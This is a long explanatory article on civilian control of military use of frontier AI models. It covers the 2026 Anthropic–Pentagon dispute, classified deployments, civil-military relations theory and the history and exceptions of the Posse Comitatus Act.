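# Civilian Control of Military Access to Frontier AI and Computing Power

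## What is civilian control of military AI?

Civilian control of the military is the legal authority of civilian officials to decide what the armed forces do. In a democracy, those officials are elected or answer to someone who is. They decide whether to go to war, what to buy and whom to promote, and officers carry out those decisions even when they disagree. Civilian control of military AI is the same authority over software that can read intelligence reports, write code, pick out vehicles in drone footage or draft a plan of attack. In the mid-2020s, armed forces began to run commercial AI models on their secret networks. Private companies had built those models, and the officials with legal authority over the armed forces often could not make such models themselves.

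Civilian control is easily confused with "human control" of AI, which concerns whether the people using a system supervise what it does. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence, warns of a loss of human control: as militaries hand over more tasks to AI, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will not be able to supervise everything it does. Civilian control can fail even when human control is kept, for example if an officer checks every output of a targeting system by hand and then strikes a city the president told him to leave alone.

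### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Older military AI systems mostly did one job each. Project Maven, for example, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, says the shift to general-purpose models began in June 2017, when Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. These models learn broad patterns from vast amounts of data, and users can apply them to many tasks, including military ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples.

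The generality of AI models matters for civilian control because buying a model does not show what it will be used for. A ministry that buys a missile knows roughly what the missile is for, but the same AI model can summarise maintenance logs and later sort intercepted messages.

Developers make a model by training it. Their software goes through the data repeatedly, making small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. For a frontier model, this takes months and a very large data centre. Running the trained model requires much less computing power. A computer does arithmetic on the user's input (the prompt) using the weights, which no longer change, and returns an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

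Compute means the chips, data centres and power that both jobs need. Training infrastructure is the part of compute large enough to build or substantially retrain a frontier model. The Belfer Center group thinks private firms have a significant advantage over governments at every stage, from designing the chips to training the models.

### From the company's cloud to a classified network

An ordinary business uses a model over the internet. Its prompts go to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a request, close an account or quickly replace the model.

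The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has styled the Department of War since September 2025) has its own networks. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material, and both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Commercial frontier models now run on both classified and unclassified systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The main unclassified platform is GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.3 million users after five months. Eight companies have agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified systems, according to the Department of War's *The War Department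 Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

A lawsuit made public how much control a developer gives up when it hands a model to the military. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after the department shut it out of defence work. The best technical account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic has handed a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" that copy. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

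The copy is also static. Nobody can patch it, so any change requires training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one. In this setting, Anthropic's usage policy, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, was only a contractual promise. Most of these facts come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector and support the company's case, but the government offered nothing to rebut them.

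The network alone does not settle the matter, though. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment, never on devices in the field, with cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". OpenAI also says that it runs the safety software around the model and keeps full discretion over it. If the system works this way in practice, OpenAI has kept some of the blocking power that Anthropic gave up at delivery. However, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which came to light through a public-records lawsuit by The Intercept.

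A developer can also limit a model's use before handing it over, by training it to refuse certain requests. That training stays in the weights after delivery. In September 2026 a federal appeals court counted this against Anthropic. The majority wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The district court had stressed what Anthropic could not do after delivery, which can be true of the same model.

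### Use, weights, compute and data

Anyone who wants to control military AI can do so through four things: the use of a model, possession of its weights, the compute it runs on, and the data people give it.

Rules about **use** are easy to write but hard to check. A contract or statute may allow intelligence summaries and forbid tracking citizens, but the same model can do both, and only someone who can see the prompts or logs will know which it did. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about "any lawful use" terms, which let the military use a model for anything the law permits. Some use may fall outside contracts altogether. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to a NIPRNet system for about two months. According to IBTimes UK, Accenture told reporters that independent investigators had found the allegations without merit.

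**Weights.** A government with its own copy of a model's weights needs the vendor's consent to get the next version, but not to use the current one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further, arguing for models that the government develops itself or open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) designed for defence. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* calls for the government to hold the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one. Both pieces treat dependence on the vendor as the danger. But a vendor that cannot reach a copy also cannot stop someone from misusing it. Buyers can also reduce their dependence without owning a model, by making vendors interchangeable. US Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models,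 according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

**Compute.** A command that has the weights but no spare chips cannot run a model for many users, and the owner of a data centre can in principle switch it off. Over a longer period the training infrastructure matters more, since a military that cannot train frontier models continues to depend on the firms that can. Compute is also the most visible of the four, because data centres are large and use a lot of power, whereas a model's weights fit on a few disks.

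**Data.** A model on its own can draw only on its training. Inside a classified network, it can also work with satellite images, intercepted calls or files on named people. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see the joining of frontier models, cloud infrastructure and operational data on those networks as the real shift in US military AI. It matters whether the data goes into a prompt or into training because, as the Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* points out, a model trained on personal or classified information may draw on it in later answers even if it never recites it. Keeping the networks separate helps by restricting each body of information to people with the right clearance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that AI is becoming part of how armed forces acquire, filter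 and act on knowledge. If so, the people who choose a model's inputs have some say over what information reaches the civilian minister.

### Who can order, fund, forbid, inspect or refuse

In the United States, the president and the defence secretary head the chain of command, the line of people through whom an order lawfully passes. They can order or forbid uses of military AI and choose or drop its suppliers. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a social media post, and several cut off access within days.

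Carrying out such an order can take much longer. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that the military reportedly used Claude in launching its operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk. The president had allowed six months for the change, so this was not disobedience. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, according to Vincent.

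Congress can fund a programme or cut its funding, forbid a use by statute, and require officials to report. Requiring reports is the mildest of these powers, and officials can comply in form but not in substance. Under one procurement law, the secretary may exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" only after telling congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. When a company sued, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Secretary Hegseth had sent six identical letters without this explanation.

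Judges can declare an act unlawful and order officials to stop, but only after somebody brings a case, and they are wary of interfering in a war. In March 2026 Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend its exclusion. The court refused in April, citing its reluctance to take on "judicial management" of how the Department of War obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the end of September Anthropic had won in California under one statute and lost in Washington under another with a broader definition of risk, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

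Companies can decline to sell AI to the military, attach conditions to its use, or train the model to refuse a task. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Company executives are civilians in the everyday sense, but they hold no public office and voters cannot remove them. Their refusals may limit what a military does, but they are not civilian control, which belongs to officials acting under law. Officials can also get around a refusal by finding another vendor or trying to compel the company to comply. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the name of national defence.

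All of these people need to know what is going on before they can act. Oversight is the power to see what officials did and to demand an account of it, with or without the power to stop them. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, explains why oversight of military AI is so weak. A judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, but in the military, classification keeps the data away from outside evaluators, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and judges defer to the executive's own assessments. Parts of the Pentagon's AI strategy are in classified annexes. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, from August 2026, announces that the company will help oversight bodies develop expertise and tools. They probably need the help, although it would come from a company whose products they are supposed to examine.

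### Disobedient soldiers and unlawful orders

The classic worry about civilian control is that generals will seize power, ignore orders or tell ministers only what suits them. Scholars have long theorized about why most armies do none of this. AI could make the worry more serious if a command held models and data that its civilian superiors could not inspect.

Abuse by civilian leaders is a different problem, in which the military obeys an unlawful order from a president or minister, for instance to spy on political opponents. Civilian control in the narrow sense has worked, but the limits on the executive have failed.

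Measures to prevent military disobedience can make this kind of abuse easier. Suppose a legislature that fears a rogue general requires a digital key from the defence secretary's office to run any model on a classified network. It also removes the power of everyone else, including commanders, military lawyers and the vendor, to block the model. The general can no longer act alone, but if the secretary orders a list of protest organisers, nobody below the secretary can stop the model from compiling it. If several people held vetoes instead, any of them could stop the list, but any of them could also stop a lawful operation that an elected government wants.

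The Anthropic dispute involved a similar distinction between who decides and what they should do. Hegseth and Michael were talking about who decides. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and after the appeals ruling Michael welcomed the end of private opinions "in the chain of command". Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was about what any decision-maker, even one properly elected or appointed, should do to Americans with a tool that lawmakers had not foreseen. Someone can consistently believe that vendors should not command the army and still ask what restrains the people who do.

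### A case

Unrest breaks out in an American city, and a military command wants to know who is moving where. It has a frontier model on a classified network and a large file of location records from phones in the city. An officer asks the model to identify which phones were near the clashes on more than one night, which ones travel together, and where each one spends the night. No soldier stops anyone or enters a house. Who could refuse the officer's request?

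The officer's superiors, up to the secretary and the president, could stop the request, provided that it reaches them and did not come from them. A vendor in Anthropic's position would never see the prompt, so it could have acted only during training, before delivery. A vendor that runs its own safety software might catch the request, but it would then have to decide whether one city for one week counts as "mass" surveillance. Whoever held the phone records could have refused to hand them over. Congress could have forbidden the practice in advance. A judge could halt it but would need a plaintiff, and the people in the file do not know they are in it.

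If the contract allows any lawful use, the answer depends on whether the sorting is lawful. The Posse Comitatus Act, the main statute that keeps American soldiers out of policing, dates from 1878.

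## What keeps armed forces obedient to civilians?

The Posse Comitatus Act restrains soldiers only if they obey it, because they are better armed than anyone who might enforce it. Any army strong enough to defend a state could also take it over. Coups are rare in long-established democracies, where the more common problem is that officers know more about war than the ministers who command them and can use that knowledge to steer decisions that belong to the ministers.

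### Professional officers

Most American officers learn about civilian control from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), on which military education still relies heavily, according to a book review from NDU Press (2025). Huntington saw the officer corps as a profession with its own expertise, responsibilities and group identity. Under his model of **objective control**, civilians decide policy and grand strategy, officers run operations and tactics, and neither interferes in the other's work. In return for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state" (quoted in Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State*). Huntington thought this arrangement would make an army politically weak but militarily strong.

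The alternative is **subjective control**, which means making the military resemble the society around it. Huntington expected this to produce worse control and worse armies. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2020) reports that Canada's armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963 and that politicians have mostly ignored them. Canada has still not had a coup, which is awkward for Huntington's prediction of worse control.

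The theory itself also has problems. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether newer ideas about civilian control suit African states, points out that Huntington's definition is close to circular, because professionalism is supposed to make officers obey civilians, but obeying civilians is part of what makes them professional. One way to avoid this is to treat autonomy as something civilians grant officers in exchange for obedience. But the historian Richard Kohn, whom the article cites, objects that civilians who stay out of military affairs have less control over them.

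AI makes the division of labour harder to apply. Choosing software for a command's intelligence staff looks like an operational matter, so under Huntington's rule officers would decide it. Whether the software may search files on citizens is a policy question. But officers who choose a general-purpose model may also have settled that question, without any minister noticing.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that anyone could keep the military and civilian spheres apart. In *The Professional Soldier* (Janowitz 1971, first published in 1960), he distinguished "absolutist" officers, who aim for total victory, from "pragmatists", who see war as one tool of foreign policy alongside economics and ideology. He wanted the military to become a "constabulary force", always ready to act but committed to using as little force as possible. He was describing how armies should behave abroad, not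 proposing that they police their own citizens.

Janowitz held that military decisions are political, so officers should understand politics and share many of the values of the society they serve. If the military became too isolated, its interests might drift away from that society's. *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) contrasts Huntington's neutral, isolated profession with Janowitz's politically sensitive, integrated one. Yet both men relied on officers' willingness to submit, and neither explained in much detail what a minister should do when a general quietly ignores him in day-to-day work.

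### Monitoring and punishment

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who also wrote about civilian custody of nuclear weapons, tried to fill this gap in *Armed servants* (2003). He borrowed a model that economists use for employers and employees. The civilian is the "principal", who wants something done, and the officer is the "agent", who does it. The agent may have different aims and usually knows more about the job.

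Feaver called obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking". A hard-working general can still shirk, for example by spending eighteen hours a day on a plan the president rejected, or by exaggerating the cost of an operation he dislikes. Feaver would count this as shirking even if the general's judgement is better than the president's because, in Feaver's words, "civilians have the right to be wrong". Civilians also have the right to choose which decisions to leave to officers.

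Civilians choose how closely to watch the armed forces. They can promote officers they expect to be reliable, or rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to complain when something goes wrong, which Feaver called "fire alarms". They can also use "police patrols", such as audits, hearings and compulsory reports. The most intrusive option is to take back a power they had delegated. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that closer monitoring costs more, and that civilians are likely to do less of it as the cost rises.

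Officers then decide whether to comply based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them. Punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement at a lower rank and court martial. Feaver's main addition to the economists' model was that punishment is not automatic. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined two cases they considered indisputable insubordination. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but served out his term.

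A simplified version of the officer's choice is:

**comply if (chance of detection × punishment) > gain from defying**

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an officer gains 10 by defying an order and loses 25 if punished. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so the officer defies the order. If the chance is 0.6, the expected loss is 15, so the officer complies. The officer's decision changes when the chance of detection reaches 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4.

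If civilians punish only half of the officers they catch, the expected punishment at a 0.6 chance of being caught falls from 15 to 7.5, and the officer defies the order again. Better surveillance of the army therefore achieves little if presidents are afraid to fire popular generals.

The same calculation can include professional honour. If officers would be ashamed to disobey, their gain from disobedience might be 5 instead of 10, and even a 0.3 chance of detection would be enough to deter them. Feaver could therefore keep Huntington's professionalism as one influence among several. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each military service to Feaver's model.

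Feaver also tested Huntington's account of the Cold War. Huntington had argued that the United States could stay secure only by exchanging its liberal values for conservative ones. Instead, American society became more individualistic, courts extended individual rights, and the country prevailed. Feaver found that civilians had not adopted objective control either, by many of Huntington's own indicators. This counts against Huntington's prediction more than it confirms Feaver's model. That model can fit many outcomes, because the size of the "gain" from disobedience is hard to observe except by seeing whether an officer disobeyed.

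### Logs, expertise and unlawful orders

AI could make monitoring officers much less work. When they use a model on a military network, the system can record every prompt and answer with a name and time. An auditor, perhaps with another model's help, could search months of these records in an afternoon. In Feaver's terms, this is a police patrol, and it could raise the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.6 for someone who can read the logs. If the logs stay inside the command that made them, the minister's chance of catching anyone barely changes.

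Ministers also have to understand the information the military provides. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, Marquette University political scientist Risa Brooks argues that AI will make this harder by widening the existing information gap between officers and civilians. She expects political appointees to need technical training to do their jobs. Officers may struggle to explain why a machine recommended something, and civilians may suspect them of using the machine as an excuse to get the policy they wanted.

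A general might tell the defence secretary that an operation needs 60,000 troops, citing a model's simulations. The general may be reporting an honest result, or his staff may have changed the assumptions until they got the number they wanted. A reader might be able to tell which from the full log, but only if they know which assumptions matter.

Her example of an inscrutable recommendation comes from the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves was so strange that Lee left the room to think about it. She says civilians may discount such advice or consult machines of their own. Consulting their own machines could narrow the gap. A defence secretary's staff with the same model and data could easily get a second opinion by rerunning the simulations with different assumptions. But they would need the data, and the command may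 control it.

She also expects officers' exclusive expertise to shrink as the military works more closely with technology firms, and thinks some officers may resist. Her precedent is General Matthew Ridgway, who campaigned in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's strategy of massive nuclear retaliation because he feared it would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. This is a forecast, and the Anthropic dispute went differently, with civilian officials on one side and a company on the other.

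Another drawback of logging is that it also catches officers who disobey for good reasons. An officer who receives an unlawful order, such as one to compile a list of protest organisers, might once have quietly ignored it. If the work goes through a logged system, a superior can see within hours that nobody has run the search. The formula does not distinguish between refusing an unlawful order and any other disobedience, so raising the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the officer obey lawful and unlawful orders alike.

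Feaver's model does not solve this problem. *Agency Theory* argues for "foolish working" over "enlightened shirking", meaning that officers should argue against a bad plan and then carry it out. That is a reasonable rule for unwise orders, which elected leaders are entitled to give, but it does not justify obeying unlawful orders.

A real risk of punishment for obeying an unlawful order would make an officer more likely to refuse it. With the same illustrative numbers, refusal is worth 10 to the officer and brings an expected punishment of 15, leaving the officer 5 worse off. Suppose a court would also impose a punishment of 25 on an officer who carried out the order. If the chance of the court finding out is 0.1, the expected punishment for obeying is 2.5, so the officer obeys. If the logs also go to an inspector outside the chain of command and the chance rises to 0.6, the expected punishment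 is 15, so the officer refuses. The effect of logging on unlawful orders therefore depends a great deal on who else receives the logs.

### Rival forces

Feaver limited his model to countries where officers already accept that civilians may punish them. Elsewhere, trying to punish officers can set off a coup. *Agency Theory* argues that he was too cautious, because regional organisations can punish plotters from outside. The Southern African Development Community, for example, intervened in Lesotho in 1998 over a suspected coup. But when the African Union acted against Mauritania after the 2005 coup there, it did not reverse the coup.

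Many rulers have instead relied on **counterbalancing**, which means dividing armed force among rival organisations. A president who distrusts the army creates a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force that could fight it.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether this works in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), which combined data on countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. Her later book used data on 110 countries over fifty years. Twelve of the sixteen coup attempts she examined in detail failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

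De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival armed forces. This may be because plotters find it harder to coordinate several organisations, or because members of the rival force have their own reasons to fight back. Her evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

However, counterbalancing does not reduce coup attempts, and creating a new rival force is associated with more of them. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while The Strategy Bridge reports no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin attributes the extra attempts to resentment in the regular army. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a ruler who hears rumours of a coup has good reason to create a militia.

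De Bruin also checked whether military strength could confound her results and found, reassuringly, that it correlates only weakly with either coup success or counterbalancing. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) still wanted to see whether the results hold up under different measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups, which he considered consistent with De Bruin's findings.

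In an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, De Bruin said counterbalancing can harm a country's military effectiveness and create incentives to repress civilians. If the rival force resists a coup, the fighting can grow into a civil war.

Applying this idea to AI by giving each service its own models and data centre, so that no single command could seize them all, would make it harder for plotters to coordinate. But De Bruin found that this mattered less than having people with a reason to resist, whom a second data centre would not provide. AI that replaced such people could make a coup easier.

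### Is the military still the main danger?

All these theories assume that the military is the institution most able to take power by force. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) calls this assumption out of date. She is a Georgetown law professor who has held senior Pentagon posts (and is not the Risa Brooks who wrote about information gaps). The framers of the US Constitution worried about armies because armies had a near-monopoly on mass coercion. Today, she argues, civilian agencies, companies and even individuals can coerce large numbers of people through cyberattacks, disinformation, control of communications or engineered viruses.

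Her most striking case is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led in early 2025. A small team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government without armed force. Within weeks they had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending, using AI to help choose some of the targets. Pentagon staff also lost their jobs.

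She also points to Musk's Starlink satellite network, which the US military relies on for some of its communications. Musk refused to provide service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack, so one businessman could block an army's operation.

Musk and the DOGE team had different kinds of power. Musk could withhold a service from Ukraine's army but could not order it to attack somewhere else. An AI company that refuses a military request is in a similar position. The DOGE team could give instructions that people followed, but its authority came from the president. Its work looks more like a president using civilian staff and computers to do quickly what might once have taken much longer, and less like a new rival to the state. Rosa Brooks acknowledges that lawsuits were pending when she wrote and that some of the results might change.

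Her other examples are weaker. She grants that it is hard to measure how much AI-generated disinformation has affected elections. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly three thousand people, but they could not have governed a town. Taking over a country requires making people keep obeying, and armed forces are still unusually good at that.

Her own evidence also gives reasons to keep watching the military. She describes how President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025 and dismissed many senior officers, including the services' top lawyers. The NDU Press review gives the defence scholar Kori Schake's two tests of healthy civil-military relations: whether the president can fire military leaders with impunity, and whether the military carries out policies it disagrees with. The United States has consistently passed both, but it would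 also pass them if a president dismissed every general who objected to an unlawful order and the rest obeyed.

Rosa Brooks makes a good case that civilian control is not enough to protect a democracy, but she does not show that it has stopped mattering. Her argument also reveals a gap in any AI rule that applies only to the armed forces. The officer's search for phones near a clash needs a model, some computing power and a file of location records, and a civilian agency can have all of these. If the generals refused to do the search, a president could give the job to that agency, and a law that binds only soldiers would not stop the agency.

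## Has the law kept soldiers out of policing?

The Posse Comitatus Act, a single sentence, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who wilfully uses the armed forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it (Zdatny, *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act*, 2026). The Latin phrase means the power of the county, and refers to the residents a sheriff could summon to help him catch a criminal or put down a riot. Soldiers have mostly obeyed the Act, although prosecutors have hardly ever used it.

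### A rider on an army budget

In the 1850s Attorney General Caleb Cushing advised that soldiers belonged to the posse like any other citizens, so a federal marshal could call them out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* traces the Act back to this opinion. The question arose over the capture of escaped slaves, and the government soon relied on Cushing's opinion to use troops in the conflict over slavery in Kansas.

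After the Civil War, federal troops continued to enforce the law in the defeated southern states. By 1877 there was evidence that Republican governments in more than one of those states owed their survival to the army, and that soldiers may have influenced the disputed presidential election of 1876. The Democratic House added a ban on using troops this way to the army funding bill. The Republican Senate refused it, and the session ended without an army budget. Congress then funded the army in a special session, without the ban. When army funding next came up, the House tried again, the Senate gave way, and the ban became law on 18 June 1878.

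In 1878, Americans' old distrust of soldiers among civilians served a party that wanted the army to stop protecting its opponents and the Black voters who supported them. The distrust was real and went back to the British troops in Boston, and Americans now widely regard the Act as an expression of it.

The Act also ended a form of civilian control, in which soldiers serving in a posse took orders from a civilian marshal. In 1879 the governor of Nebraska asked for a company of soldiers to help guard a court during the trial of an outlaw while part of his gang was still at large. The secretary of war refused because troops could no longer serve as a posse, though the governor could ask the president for troops under military command if things got worse. Some critics think the change did harm because people came to see soldiers sent in this way as an independent force imposing something like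 martial law.

The Act at first covered only the army, possibly because its sponsors had attached it to an army bill, although an early draft had included the navy. Congress added the Air Force in 1956 and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in December 2021, according to the official notes on govinfo. Before the 2021 change, Pentagon regulations already placed much the same limits on policing by sailors and marines.

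### When do soldiers "execute the laws"?

Read literally, the words might stop a soldier from delivering the mail. Courts have narrowed them with tests that came out of prosecutions after the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, a village on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, where the military had helped federal officers who were besieging Native American activists. A judge looks for any of these:

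- the police made "direct active use" of military investigators;
- the use of the military "pervaded the activities" of the police;
- soldiers subjected citizens to power that was "regulatory, prescriptive, or compulsory in nature".

Suppose police are about to search a house for stolen rifles. If the army lends them an armoured vehicle, it has probably not broken the law. If a military investigator goes undercover to buy one of the rifles, the police are making direct use of him. If army officers plan and run the whole operation, military help pervades it. If soldiers close the street and turn back cars, they are compelling citizens, even if they take no part in the search itself.

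Courts have found no violation in the vast majority of cases. Judges in the Wounded Knee cases disagreed about whether soldiers could maintain the equipment they had lent. The Act also lets soldiers act for a military purpose when the police also benefit. For example, military police may arrest an armed felon who runs onto their base and hand him over to the civilian police. Judges have disagreed about how strong the military connection must be when soldiers act off base.

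The Pentagon's instruction is stricter than the case law. Troops who help the police may not make arrests, search, interrogate, collect evidence, control crowds or traffic, staff checkpoints or carry out surveillance. Congress requires the ban on arrests and searches, but the department wrote much of the rest itself, and a defence secretary could presumably change it.

### The exceptions

Colonel William Winthrop, a military lawyer of the time, thought the new Act was "a mere impediment" to presidential power, because a president who met organised resistance could always invoke the Insurrection Act. Congress has added many exceptions since.

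**The Insurrection Act** is a group of statutes, with roots in the 1790s, that let the president use the regular forces or the National Guard at home. A state can ask for help against an insurrection. The president can also act without the state's consent when resistance obstructs federal law, or when state authorities fail to protect people's constitutional rights. He must issue a proclamation ordering the "insurgents" to go home. In 1919 and 1920, however, federal troops intervened in labour disputes and other minor disturbances 29 times without one, under a wartime policy that let local officials ask the army directly for help. The government dropped the policy in 1921 because it was seen as misusing the troops.

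The wording leaves much to the president's judgement. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, said he can act only if there is an actual obstruction of federal law or a breakdown in a state's ability to protect federal rights. Its lawyers could change that position, as they did that year with parts of a 2001 opinion on using troops against terrorists inside the country.

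**The National Guard** consists of part-time soldiers who normally answer to their state's governor. Whether they may do police work depends on their legal status at the time.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Federal service | President | Federal government | Yes |

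A National Guard soldier who can lawfully direct traffic round a protest under a governor's command could break federal law by doing the same job after the president "federalises" his unit. Title 32 status, named after the part of the US Code that governs the Guard, is useful to a president who wants soldiers to do police work, because he can pay for the mission while a friendly governor stays formally in command. Washington, D.C. has no governor, and the president commands its Guard directly.

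**Help for the police.** Since 1981 Congress has allowed the armed forces to lend equipment to civilian police, maintain it and in some cases operate it, especially against drug trafficking. Later laws allowed help in cases involving chemical and biological weapons (1996), bombings (2015) and transnational organised crime (2016). The help must not weaken the military, the police generally have to pay for it, and soldiers still may not make arrests.

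**The Coast Guard** is a branch of the armed forces that has police powers by statute. It grew partly out of the Revenue Cutter Service, a civilian agency that enforced the law at sea, and is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security. Navy ships on drug patrols can carry Coast Guard members to do the policing.

The most contested exception is the **power to protect federal property and staff**, which presidents have long claimed as part of their constitutional office. The Pentagon asserts this power in its regulations, along with a power to deal with sudden emergencies. The Act allows only exceptions that the Constitution "expressly" authorises, and the Constitution does not mention sending soldiers to guard federal buildings. The 1878 debates do not settle whether an implied power is enough. The House's negotiator thought "expressly" ruled out implied powers, while the Senate's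 negotiator thought the word could stay in without affecting the president's powers, and each told his own chamber that its view had prevailed.

### Who enforces the Act?

The Congressional Research Service found no officially reported prosecution in the Act's first 140 years, though there appear to have been two soon after it passed. Prosecutions are rare partly because the Act punishes only those who act "wilfully", and a court would probably convict only someone who deliberately disregarded the law. A soldier whose superiors told him a task was legal has a good defence. Another reason is that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the same president who ordered the deployment.

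Defendants have tried to enforce the Act by asking judges to throw out evidence that soldiers gathered. The leading case is *United States v. Walden*, in which the Treasury used three marines undercover to investigate firearms offences. The appeals court agreed that this broke the rules but let the evidence in. It saw no deliberate violation, thought a repeat unlikely, and noted that the Act provides only for criminal punishment. It also warned that "widespread or repeated violations" might lead it to exclude evidence in future. Despite that warning, later courts have mostly refused to exclude evidence. A Ninth Circuit panel excluded evidence from a Navy search of civilian computers, but the full court reversed it. In three state cases, though, judges excluded evidence from military undercover agents who had targeted civilian drug dealers.

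The Act has helped a few defendants in another way. Some of the Wounded Knee activists were tried for obstructing officers "lawfully engaged" in their duties. Because of evidence that the military's help might have been unlawful, the prosecution could not prove that the officers were lawfully engaged. Few other crimes require the government to prove that its own conduct was lawful.

Some courts have held that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. One appeals court said a violation might be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which would let the victim sue the officials responsible, but such cases are rare. States have their own lawyers and can complain that the federal government has taken over their National Guard, and they have brought most of the important cases since 2025.

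### Los Angeles, Chicago and Washington

In June 2025 protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles turned violent in places. President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, and sent about 700 marines. He relied on a little-used statute, section 12406, rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets the president federalise the Guard against an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

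California sued, and US District Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the troops to the governor. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order within days. The judges wrote that their review of the president's decision had to be "highly deferential" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit*, 2025).

Breyer then considered what the troops had done after they arrived. In September 2025 he ruled that they had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters and traffic blockades for immigration officers, according to *Federal judge rules Trump's use of National Guard in L.A. was illegal* (Fitzgerald, 2025). Only about 300 of the troops remained by then. The ruling applied only in California, and the administration appealed.

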